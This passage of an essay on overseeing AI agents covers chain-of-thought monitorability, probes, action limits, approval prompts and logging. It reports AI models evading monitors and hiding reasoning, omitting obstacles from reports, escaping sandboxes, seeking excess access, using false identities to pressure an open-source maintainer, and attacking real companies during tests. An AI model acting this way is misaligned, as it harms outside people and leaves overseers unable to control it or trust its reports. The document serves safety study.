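A company can break this rule by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's admission that graders had seen the reasoning in some of the training of its recent models. OpenAI investigated and concluded that the mistake had not damaged monitorability, and Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis. This is somewhat reassuring about those models, but companies still need a way to notice such mistakes, and outsiders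 usually depend on the company to disclose them.

The rule also leaves indirect pressure on the reasoning. The same weights produce the reasoning and the final answer, so training a model to write polished answers may polish its reasoning too. A developer that rewards short reasoning to save money gets less text to read. The more a model can work out within a single pass through its layers, the less it needs to write.

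Bakker and Anwar think a hands-off policy gives up too much. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, posted in December, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information, which is the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

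Here C is the chain of thought, Y is the output, and H is uncertainty measured in bits. If an agent is equally likely to buy a ticket or to ask for approval, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If each possible chain of thought makes one of the two actions 90% likely, about 0.47 bits remain, so the chain of thought provides about 0.53 bits of information about the action.

The reward uses no monitor and no human labels, so the model isn't learning to satisfy a particular monitor or labeler. Bakker, Anwar and their co-authors tried it on three models whose reasoning had deliberately been made harder to monitor, one through compression, one through training against a monitor and one through training on artificial documents. Monitorability improved in all three. This is encouraging for models altered in these ways, but a chain of thought can be informative about an action without being faithful about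 its cause. For example, "I will buy the $590 ticket" predicts the purchase perfectly but doesn't explain it.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also measures how well a model can control its own chain of thought. It gives the model a problem and an instruction about the reasoning, such as to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" while thinking. A high score is a concern because a chain of thought that the model can shape at will is weaker evidence of its reasoning.

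When OpenAI published the first results in March 2026, it judged that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk for the time being. The study covered 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that most scored below 10% when the instruction concerned their reasoning, while the same models scored between 37.8% and 69.3% when it concerned the final answer. The Decoder gives the top score for controlling reasoning as 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* gives it as about 15.4%.

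Comparing the figures in Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* with those from March shows that the situation had changed by September.

| Model | Reported | Length of reasoning | Share of instructions followed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | March 2026 | 10,000 characters | 0.2% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | 10,000 characters | 0.3% | The Decoder |
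| GPT-5.5 Thinking | September 2026 | 750–1,250 tokens | 1.7% | Financial Express |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | 750–1,250 tokens | 16.1% | Financial Express |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 750–1,250 tokens | 60.9% | Financial Express |

The March figures are for longer reasoning, which is harder to control, so only the three September figures are directly comparable. Even so, the figure rose from 1.7% to 60.9% over two model releases.

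A model that can control its chain of thought may never use that ability to hide anything, but OpenAI's direct measurements of monitorability also got worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, states that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and that its chain of thought is less likely to include incriminating information. The system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports lower monitorability than Sol "across most output token lengths", so the decline isn't confined to very short reasoning. In adversarial tests, Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors, and the card for its November successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reports that the newer model was better at this in some tests.

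OpenAI stresses that these tests were largely artificial and that Astra behaves better than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is probably good news, but Astra is also harder to read, so the drop is weaker evidence of better behaviour to the extent that the flags depend on its reasoning.

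In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined the company's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. It used controllability and the ability to solve problems without a chain of thought as rough proxies for monitorability. Models get better at solving problems without a chain of thought as they get better at predicting text, even before any reasoning training. Some architectural changes also improve this ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can raise controllability. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

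This partly reverses the March result, in which one kind of reinforcement learning cut controllability by more than a factor of ten. Both studies may be right about the training they examined, but the earlier one was a poor guide to models released six months later. Results on monitorability go out of date quickly, so a rule that relies on them would need new tests for each model.

One of the architectural changes is the looped transformer, which runs text through the same layers several times before it writes the next token. For example, a stack of 50 layers that runs four times gives the model 200 successive steps of work without writing anything. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's use of the technique in Astra alarmed several safety experts, mainly because they expected other companies to copy it and take it further, until no one could read the reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a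 former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper that called monitorability fragile.

Even reasoning that looks faithful doesn't always help its reader. Exame describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. The reviewer missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's card doesn't give the number of records or explain the difference. Models from the same family may share blind spots, or the reasoning may have made the violations seem justified. Other researchers have found cases where the reasoning exposed problems that the actions alone did not, so this result is a reason to judge the actions on their own before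 reading the reasoning.

The chain of thought also reveals things that actions would not. In another OpenAI study from November, also reported by Exame, six models wrote that they suspected a test in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one evaluation, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real coding work. Without the chain of thought, researchers would have had little direct evidence that the models were treating the test differently from real work.

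### Summaries, later explanations and probes

Most users don't want the full text. A deployer can have another model summarise it, perhaps in three lines that give the fare, the rejected alternatives and the reason for the choice. A summary is quick to read and can leave out private details, but it can also omit an odd sentence that would have revealed a problem, so whoever investigates an incident needs the original.

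Shavit and colleagues advise against relying on reasons an agent gives after it has acted, because they are likely to be confabulated: the model invents a plausible story without any intent to deceive. A model has no complete stored record of the calculations behind an earlier action. It can reread what it wrote at the time, if that text is still available, and then it produces a likely explanation as it produces any other text. People do something similar when they explain their habits, but the person explaining is at least the same person who acted, while a deployer may be questioning a new instance of the model that has seen only the log.

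Reports on finished work have a related weakness. The November system card, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, acknowledges that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from their reports. But in its December 2025 study, OpenAI found that monitorability improved when researchers asked a model follow-up questions and read the chains of thought behind its replies, treating the replies as further evidence to examine.

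A more ambitious approach is to bypass the text and read the model's internal representations, the numbers that its layers produce as they process text. The simplest tool is a probe. Researchers collect examples of, say, honest and deceptive answers, record the numbers inside the model for each, and fit a formula that separates the two groups:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of internal numbers, w is a list of weights that the researchers fit to the examples, b is a constant, and σ converts the result into a value between 0 and 1. A high p for a new answer means that its internal numbers resemble those of the deceptive examples.

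A probe doesn't depend on the model's choice of words, and running one takes little compute. But it detects only the property its makers had examples of, and it may pick up something that accompanied deception in those examples, such as a nervous tone. A probe fitted to one model may also stop working after an update. Shavit and colleagues called such methods nascent in 2023. In 2026, OpenAI is investigating whether to monitor internal activity in addition to the chain of thought, according to Financial Express.

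Probes also give the developer more power. A user can read reasoning written in English and disagree with it, but running a probe requires access to the model's internals. The airline doesn't have that access, and a deployer that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't either. An auditor would need it as well as the transcripts.

### What disclosure costs

The most obvious drawback is the time it takes to read the reasoning. If an agent writes 2,000 words for each of 50 actions, its reasoning comes to 100,000 words. At 250 words a minute, a user would need almost seven hours to read it, probably longer than the task would have taken by hand. This is one reason Shavit and colleagues also proposed automatic monitoring. A plain list of the agent's actions is shorter and needs no interpretation.

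Readable reasoning can also make the agent more expensive to run. OpenAI found in December 2025 that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. The smaller model needs more computing power for each task, and OpenAI calls this extra computing power a "monitorability tax". Inc. Russia points out that for a company processing millions of requests, longer reasoning means higher bills and slower answers. A company that pays the tax while its competitors don't will lose some customers, which is a good argument for Kokotajlo's industry-wide standard.

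Privacy is a more difficult problem, because an agent's reasoning can repeat anything the agent knows. Someone who mentions a heart condition to get an aisle seat may find it in the chain of thought for the flight, hotel and taxi bookings. If the agent reads the user's email, the text may also contain facts about people who never agreed to this. The risk comes when deployers store the text or pass it to auditors, not when users see it on their own screens. Shavit and colleagues add that people may censor themselves once they know someone could read it.

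Companies also treat raw reasoning as a trade secret because competitors can train their own models on it, a practice called distillation. OpenAI strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation with GPT-6.2. Such protections can hinder legitimate auditors. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked the AI Security Institute to process full chains of thought only with OpenAI's own models. The institute said the restriction made its evaluations less effective and less comparable.

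These drawbacks are a reason to give different readers different amounts of information. A user could get a short summary and the list of actions, while the deployer keeps the full reasoning for a limited time. After an incident, an accredited auditor could obtain that reasoning under a duty of confidentiality. The need to keep information from competitors would then not justify withholding it from a regulator. In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), O'Keefe, who also co-wrote the 2023 white paper, and Winter go further and argue that developers should not accept less scrutable systems in exchange for more capability. Human agents owe their principals information about their work, and it would be odd to expect less from software that acts faster and in more places.

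### When a decision is spread over many subagents

Almost all of this evidence concerns one model with one chain of thought. The user reads the reasoning, finds the decision in it, and judges whether it was sound. That works for a single instance booking a flight, but much less well for a group of instances.

Suppose one subagent searches for fares and finds a non-refundable direct flight for $590. It sends a list of ten fares to a second subagent, which shortens the list and drops the refund terms to save space. A third subagent sees a direct flight within the limit and buys it. The user, who would have refused a non-refundable ticket, loses $590 when the trip is cancelled. Each chain of thought may be readable, complete and faithful, yet none contains a decision to accept a non-refundable fare, because the third subagent never received the refund terms.

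A reader would have to compare the information the first subagent had with what the third one received. Four subagents form 6 pairs that might exchange messages, which a patient person could follow, but 100 subagents form 4,950. The messages also differ from a chain of thought because a subagent writes them to get another subagent to do something. A grader that scores the group's results may well see them, so keeping private reasoning out of grading doesn't protect the messages.

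Shavit and colleagues suggest requiring agents to communicate in natural language, which would keep their messages legible but wouldn't put them in order. To explain the purchase, an investigator would need the messages, the sender's and recipient's reasoning about each one, and a record of what every subagent had read before it acted. A chain of thought does not reliably contain that record.

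## Limiting what an agent can do

People can spot a bad purchase in an agent's reasoning, but only if they read it in time. A limit on the agent's actions works even if nobody does. If the assistant in the cheesecake story has no way to pay an airline, it can't buy the ticket, whatever it writes in its chain of thought.

An agent's action space is the set of actions it can take and the tools, accounts and networks it can reach. Donnat's *Governing AI Economic Agency* distinguishes what an agent could do, what it can do and what it is permitted to do. A language model that has read thousands of booking pages could buy a flight, but it can do so only if the deployer connects it to a browser and a means of payment. Whether it is permitted to buy one depends on rules that somebody has to write and enforce.

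Limits on an agent can be enforced in the model itself, in the deployer's software that carries out the model's tool calls, or by an outside service such as a bank. Enforcement inside the model is the least certain. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that instructing a model never to send out customer data makes it less likely to do so but doesn't prevent it. A bank can still refuse a payment after the model and the deployer's software have both failed to block it.

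### Five kinds of limit

The limits below run from strongest to weakest, though the order is rough, since a well-built sandbox holds better than a badly written ban.

Some actions are dangerous enough to rule out entirely. Shavit and colleagues give control of weapons as an example. The developer can train the model to refuse, or the deployer can block the action in software. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an automatic mode in which a second model, rather than the user, reviews actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), this reviewer should never approve certain actions, such as sending a company's code or passwords to an outside address. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave the mode or run the command personally. A ban also removes the action's legitimate uses. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes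 a rule that a language model wrote to prevent spills. The rule banned a robot agent from pouring anything, so the robot couldn't water a houseplant.

Restricting tools and accounts is less drastic. An agent with a read-only database account can't delete records, because the database rejects the command. The deployer usually chooses the tools, the user chooses which accounts to connect, and the outside service enforces the limits. The main difficulty is that somebody has to work out in advance what each task needs, and people tend to grant too much access. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking. A large share of those rules were broad enough to let the agent run practically any code. Agents can also choose more access than a task needs. When an Anthropic employee asked Claude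 to set up read-only access to billing data, it chose a role with full administrative control, and the automatic reviewer caught the mismatch.

Spending and time caps limit the loss from a mistake without anyone having to foresee it. The user usually sets the spending cap, and the card company is best placed to enforce it, because a prepaid card with $60 on it can't pay for a $1,200 flight. A time cap ends the agent's authority after a set period. Shavit and colleagues suggest that deployers make agents stop at intervals until a human reviews and reauthorises them, so that no agent is accidentally left running unsupervised for long. Caps cause the most trouble on long or unpredictable jobs, where the agent may stop partway through, for example after buying only some of the ingredients for a recipe.

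A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching outside systems. The deployer builds it, and the operating system or the network enforces it, for instance by allowing connections only to listed addresses. Sandboxes suit programming better than shopping, which requires access to outside systems. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because someone must configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. In 2023, Shavit and colleagues warned that existing sandboxes might not contain very capable agents. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had first broken out of a sandbox.

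Human approval is the most flexible limit, but it requires someone to be present and paying attention. The user or deployer chooses which actions need approval, and the deployer's software pauses before each of them. An outside service, such as an airline, can add its own check. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that people who must approve every file change and command can't start a large task and walk away. If nobody is there to approve an action, the software needs a default response. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's unattended runs start in manual mode unless the user chooses another mode. In an unattended run, manual mode denies any action that needs approval unless the user allowed it in advance.

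### One policy for a purchasing agent

Suppose the user in the cheesecake story had given the assistant four rules, and the assistant then tried to buy a $1,200 plane ticket.

| Rule | Best place to enforce it | Effect on the plane ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Buy only from three named grocers | The deployer's software | Stops it, because the airline isn't on the list |
| Spend no more than $60 in total | The card company | Stops it, because the price is too high |
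| Ask before doing anything irreversible | The deployer's software | Stops it only if the software counts the ticket as irreversible |
| Permission ends after one hour | The server that issued the agent's credential | None, if the agent buys within the hour |

The list of shops blocks the ticket purchase before the price or the refund terms matter. If the user had forgotten to include the list, the cap would have blocked it.

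The approval rule can fail when a purchase is refundable only for a limited time. In Shavit and colleagues' story, the user notices the ticket too late for a refund, which suggests that one was available at first. Software that checks only whether a refund is available at the moment of purchase would class the ticket as reversible and allow the purchase without approval. Treating a purchase as irreversible if the refund period might end before the user looks would be safer.

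The same rule is too strict for groceries. Few shops take back eggs, so an agent that followed the rule literally would interrupt the user for every carton. The user could require approval only for irreversible purchases over $20, but the agent could then waste $19 at a time until it reached its spending cap.

The other rules have gaps too. A supermarket on the list may also sell holidays, in which case only the cap could stop the agent from booking a flight. An agent with an hour's permission can start a subscription that renews for years, so the policy should also ban recurring payments. If none of the three grocers stocks cream cheese, the agent fails at a task that a person would have finished by going to another shop.

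### Checking rules while the agent runs

AgentSpec, which Wang and colleagues developed at Singapore Management University, is a small programming language for writing such rules and software for enforcing them. A rule names a trigger, which is the event that makes the software consult the rule, then one or more conditions to check, and then what to do if the conditions are true. In this format, the rule about shops might look like this, with the exclamation mark meaning "not":

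```
rule @unlisted_shop
trigger purchase
check !shop_on_list
enforce stop
end
```

AgentSpec hooks into the agent's harness, the software that runs it, and can intervene before an action, after a result and when the agent finishes. For example, a rule might be triggered by plane ticket purchases and allow only airlines on a list. If the agent proposes to buy a ticket from any other airline, AgentSpec ends the run before the payment is made.

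A rule can also have the software ask the user to confirm, take some other action the rule specifies, or tell the model about the violation so that it plans again. In Wang and colleagues' example, a user tells an agent to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, but a new colleague might have the same name. Under the rule, the software asks the user to confirm any transfer to someone who isn't a verified family member, while payments to the son go through without confirmation.

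A rule takes effect only if all its conditions are true, so the list of shops and the spending cap need separate rules. If the user put both conditions into one rule, it would stop only purchases that were both from an unlisted shop and over the limit, and a $50 order from a fraudulent website would go through.

Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on 750 requests for dangerous code in 25 categories. The agent refused many of the requests on its own. It tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these, or 79%. The rate rises to 91% if two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the flaw are excluded, which may explain the paper's figure of "over 90%". The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and allowed 58 that would have done no harm, so about one flag in six was a false alarm.

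The rules also stopped every hazardous action in tests with the robot agent. Without them, the robot had carried out 79% of the instructions that risked breaking something. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26% with the rules, a loss of about one in thirteen of the safe tasks it could otherwise do. A self-driving system obeyed traffic law in all eight test scenarios. Checking the conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average, while an average run of the coding agent took 25.4 seconds.

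These are good results for foreseen risks, since the researchers wrote the coding rules from descriptions of the same 25 risks they tested them on. When OpenAI's o1 model was shown a tenth of the cases, it wrote rules that caught 87.26% of the risky code in the rest, but some of them protected only the files named in the examples and not similar files. For driving, o1 saw no examples, and its rules prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios. One rule applied the speed limit for fog and rain only in the fast lane.

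Fixed rules also can't determine whether an action is what the user wanted, but the automatic reviewer in Claude Code tries to. It doesn't review actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, or edits inside the user's project, since the user can undo those. It quickly approves or flags everything else, and reasons at length only about what it flags. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve something it shouldn't. After the reviewer refuses three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the software asks the user to decide.

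Anthropic tested this on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents, and the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4%. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, a small sample of about nine misses. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

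Rules and reviewers are therefore useful for different things. Enforcing the $60 limit takes no judgment, and using a language model for it would only add a chance of error. But a list of shops can't determine whether a request for cheesecake supplies covers a new baking tin, because that requires judgment.

### When every step is permitted

Suppose the assistant is allowed to read the user's email, because the recipe is there, and to fill in the grocer's delivery notes. While looking for the recipe, it reads a message about the user's heart operation. It then writes in the delivery notes that the customer is recovering from surgery and can't carry the bags upstairs. The note is helpful and both steps were allowed, but the grocer now has medical information that the user never meant to share.

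Kaptein and colleagues argue that many of the violations organisations care about have this form. Reading a database is harmless, and so is sending an email, but an email sent outside the company after the agent has read the database may leak data. Ordinary access control gives the same answer whatever the agent did before. They propose to evaluate each action together with the path that led to it:

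probability of a violation = f(agent, path so far, proposed action, state of the organisation)

In this scheme, writing a delivery note might carry almost no risk before the agent opens the mailbox but considerable risk afterwards. The software could then hold the note until the user has read it.

Writing the function f is harder. An agent with 20 kinds of action has 400 possible sequences of two actions and 8,000 of three, too many to write a rule for each. A more practical rule might track sensitive information and apply to any later action that could send it outside, but it would also catch harmless notes such as "please ring twice". Kaptein and colleagues make a good case for rules about paths, but they present no experiments to show how well such rules work, and they leave open how to calibrate the probabilities. AgentSpec already lets a condition refer to earlier steps, though only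 those of a single agent.

Blocking one way of doing a task can also lead an agent to try another that nobody considered. At Anthropic, when a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the automatic reviewer blocked the attempt. An agent that can write code may even build its own tool for sending email, which bypasses any check attached to the official email tool. For such agents, enforcing the limit at the network connection, which every message has to cross, is safer than enforcing it at each tool.

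### What the person approving has to see

Shavit and colleagues want people to have enough context to understand the implications of what they approve. When a user asked an assistant to buy baking supplies and it bought a plane ticket to Tokyo, a prompt that said only "Allow purchase?" would probably not have prevented the mistake, because the user was expecting a purchase. The prompt would have needed to show at least the seller, the price, what the money buys, when the refund period ends and the task the purchase is meant to serve. It could still be short, and few people would approve "$1,200 to an airline for a flight to Tokyo, for the task 'buy baking supplies'".

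The software should take these facts from the order, not from the agent's account of it. An agent that has made a mistake will tend to describe the purchase as sensible, and a persuasive description can mislead human and automatic reviewers alike. The person may also need to know about earlier steps, since knowing which files the agent has just read can change how they judge an email. But Kaptein and colleagues warn that a reviewer given too much text and too little time may approve actions without checking them.

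Frequent requests have the same effect. In its earlier account of auto mode, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests, and by August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if only 3% were bad.

To find out whether people were paying attention to permission requests, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command, which would not have run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

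The automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the humans had approved. The humans blocked only six that the reviewer had missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

The testers in the experiment worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and people may take more care with a company's live database. But the fall from 17% to 5% happened under the same artificial conditions, so low stakes alone don't explain it. Repetition probably explains at least part of it. Another limitation is that Anthropic makes both the agent and the reviewer and has a commercial interest in longer unattended runs.

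Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work, and because a language model graded the harm.

Users reject requests far more often when Claude presents a plan for a whole task, turning down 39% of these plans. A plan arrives once, before the work starts, and is written for a person to read. That suggests asking for approval of a few large decisions instead of many small ones. For example, the user would approve "buy the ingredients from the nearest grocer for about $35" once, and the software would ask again only if the agent departed from the plan. But the user approves the plan without having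 seen what the agent will encounter, so irreversible steps still need a separate check.

Shavit and colleagues suggest that actions the user reviews only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those that need approval beforehand. For example, an agent could put items in a shopping basket freely but ask before it pays. They also raise the idea of a minimum review time for high-stakes actions. That might prevent reflexive approval, but a user who has already decided may just wait for the timer to run out.

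Too many approval requests can also lead people to remove the limit. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the software not to ask again about a type of command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. A strict approval rule can leave an agent with fewer limits than a moderate rule would. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is reasonable if there are few enough changes to read properly.

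### An agent that asks a human to do it

In 2023, Shavit and colleagues described a way around all these limits, which was then a thought experiment. An agent that is barred from an action but allowed to send email could email a person and persuade them to take the action for it. The software would detect only a permitted message.

*Incident Report*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in August 2026, describes something similar. AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer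 refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

This is close to the 2023 scenario, because the agent couldn't add the code itself and tried to get the consent of someone who could. But it hadn't broken an explicit rule. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need such instructions. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. The agents used a connection that AISI had left open for downloading tools, and none of them broke out of the sandbox.

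Mythos 5 acted this way in 9 of its 43 runs and Sol in 1 of its 35, but these figures don't measure how often either would do so in ordinary use. Most of the actions belonged to one connected line of activity, so the runs were not independent. The task was also hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it had to go beyond the intended scope. AISI doesn't think the mistake fully explains the behaviour, because some agents did the same with correct instructions. It also can't say to what extent the agents mistook the outside world for part of the exercise.

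The maintainer's refusal is an example of human approval working. The maintainer was reviewing an unfamiliar contribution to a project they cared about, while the testers in Anthropic's study were reviewing many routine requests a day. AISI nevertheless says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier as a backup.

Adding a ban on deception to the prompt would have been worthwhile, but it would have relied on the model to follow it. In 2023, Shavit and colleagues proposed confining agents to monitored network channels. AISI is now building finer network controls for these exercises, as it had already done for its other evaluations, and will require staff to justify internet access each time. An agent that can download from a short list of sites but can't post anywhere has few ways to write to a stranger. These limits make the exercise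 less realistic, however, because a real attacker would have the whole internet, and the exercise was supposed to measure what the models could do in an attacker's position.

### A limit that existed only in the prompt

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), dated 30 July, a few days before AISI's report, describes a different failure. A review of 141,006 test runs found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The prompt had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

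The written limit was worse than no limit here, because telling a model that it has no internet connection gives it a reason to treat every system it finds as part of the exercise. In four of the runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web address, and the model attacked the real company. In another run, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems.

As a failure of setup, this has a fairly simple remedy. Before the agent starts, someone can try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox, and cancel the run if the attempt succeeds. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have checked the connections more carefully. The test should be assigned to one company, because when one writes the prompt and another runs the machines, each may assume that the other has done it.

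The setup doesn't explain everything the models did. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real. Mythos 5 noted early on that its action would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. A newer internal model stopped once it concluded that the target was real, though later than Anthropic would have liked. In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (the models' tendency to act as people intend). It later withdrew that diagnosis and attributed the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*.

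Both diagnoses can be right, because the open connection made the harm possible and the models' reasoning led them to use it. The later diagnosis makes the sandbox more important, because a deployer can't rely on a model to detect a missing limit if it tends to interpret ambiguous evidence in favour of carrying on. noze also reports that an automatic monitor flagged about 50% of actions when given the actions alone, but only 1% when also given the model's reasoning. This supports Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's explanations from the reviewer in Claude Code.

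### What a permission attaches to

The purchasing policy let "the agent" spend $60. If "the agent" means each running instance, and the assistant starts four subagents to shop in parallel, the four can spend $240 without breaking the rule. The cap has to apply to the task, with one total shared by all the instances working on it.

A shared total can also fail if two subagents check the balance at the same moment. If both see $60 left and each spends $40, they overspend by $20. A prepaid card avoids this because the card company deducts one payment before it authorises the next. Software that enforces the cap itself has to do the same, for instance by reserving the money before a subagent places its order.

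A ban should apply to the deployed system, so that every instance starts with it. An expiry time should apply to the user's grant of permission, so that all instances lose their authority together and a new copy doesn't get extra time. An approval should cover one action by one instance. If the user lets the assistant buy a $30 baking tin, a subagent that reads about this in the assistant's notes doesn't have permission to buy another.

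Copies often inherit more than anyone intended. Instances that share a key share all the access it gives, and a new instance that starts with a copy of an old one's context also gets its record of earlier approvals. Even within one session, Claude Code's automatic reviewer wrongly treated approval of an earlier, similar action as consent to a new one.

Subagents also make authorization harder to judge, because a subagent's task comes from another agent but appears in its context where a user's request would normally be. Anthropic found that delegated tasks therefore "look fully authorized" to a reviewer that sees only the subagent. If the main agent decides on its own to delete some old files and delegates the job, the reviewer may conclude that the user asked for it. To prevent this, Claude Code checks the task when the main agent delegates it, while the user's real request is still visible,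 and can refuse it. It checks the subagent's actions again when the results come back, in case something the subagent read has hijacked it. If it finds a problem then, it only adds a warning, because the actions have already happened.

The safest default is the rule used for delegation credentials, that permissions can only shrink at each handover. A person or the parent agent then has to decide what each subagent needs, which takes effort and will sometimes leave a subagent unable to finish its task. The agent should not be able to change the rules. Donnat argues that an agent that can change its own authorisation has received a degree of agency and not just autonomy, because it can set boundaries that its principal would otherwise set. By default, Claude Code blocks the agent from editing its own permission settings.

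Agents can also pass on access without a formal handover. During AISI's exercise, one agent left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, explaining how to reuse accounts it had created. Later agents found the accounts and used them. Rules about parents and subagents would not have applied, because none of these agents had started another. To prevent this, AISI would have had to find and close the accounts when the first run ended.

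Agents that each keep to their own permissions can still break a rule together. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank that must keep its advisers' confidential information away from its traders. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then asks a trading agent for help with a task. Their exchange may combine information that the bank has to keep apart, although each action was permitted. A check that follows one agent at a time can't detect this, because the violation depends on what both agents did.

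## Recording and monitoring what agents do

A bank has to compare what its advisory agent and its trading agent did to know whether they broke a rule together. Staff can do this afterwards from activity logs. Software can also do it by monitoring the agents in real time, which allows someone to interrupt them while they run.

Chan and colleagues use a messaging app to explain the difference between filtering and logging. A filter can delete a harmful message at once without the company keeping a copy of anyone's chats, while a log keeps copies for later study. A deployer can use either without the other. This matters to business customers, who may accept a filter but not want their trade secrets in another company's records.

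### Activity logs

For an agent that books flights, a log might contain the user's request, the searches the agent ran, the fares a website returned and the ticket the agent bought. The log can also record changes to the agent, such as an update to the model's weights. Chan and colleagues suggest separate logs for tool use, reasoning, self-criticism and memory, because different readers need different logs.

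The least intrusive log holds only a summary ("booked one flight, $590") or a sample of the agent's actions. A fuller log records every action above some level of importance, such as all purchases. The most detailed log records everything, and a regulator could require the deployer to keep one, which is easiest to justify in high-risk settings. A summary would show that an agent bought a ticket, but not that a subagent had left out the refund terms. A detailed log would show both, but it costs more to store, takes more skill to read and exposes more about the user.

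Deployers and tool providers, such as an airline with a booking interface, can both keep logs. The deployer's log shows how a tool affected the agent's behaviour as a whole, while the airline's shows what agents did to the airline. The airline has its own incentive to keep a log, because it can help the airline find abuse and redesign the interface.

How long to keep a log depends on how late the harm might appear. Some cloud companies offer language models with a promise not to log, though Chan and colleagues note that Google's version still allowed 72 hours of storage. But if an agent screens job applicants, interviews them, hires them and assesses their work, any bias might become visible only after years and only across many companies, so its logs may have to be kept after the agent is retired.

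Access can vary in detail, from totals to records with names, and in quantity. A reader may get a few specified records on request, the results of approved searches, or everything. Differential privacy adds a little random noise to statistics so that nobody can work out an individual's record from the totals. Chan and colleagues say each reader should get the minimum they need for a legitimate purpose.

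### Real-time monitoring

Chan and colleagues' examples of monitoring differ in how much a monitor has to read, though they don't rank them as they do logs. The least demanding kind only counts activity, for instance to enforce a limit on how much one user's agents may do. A monitor that checks whether an agent is using a forbidden tool has to see each action, and one that checks for leaks of sensitive information has to read the content as well.

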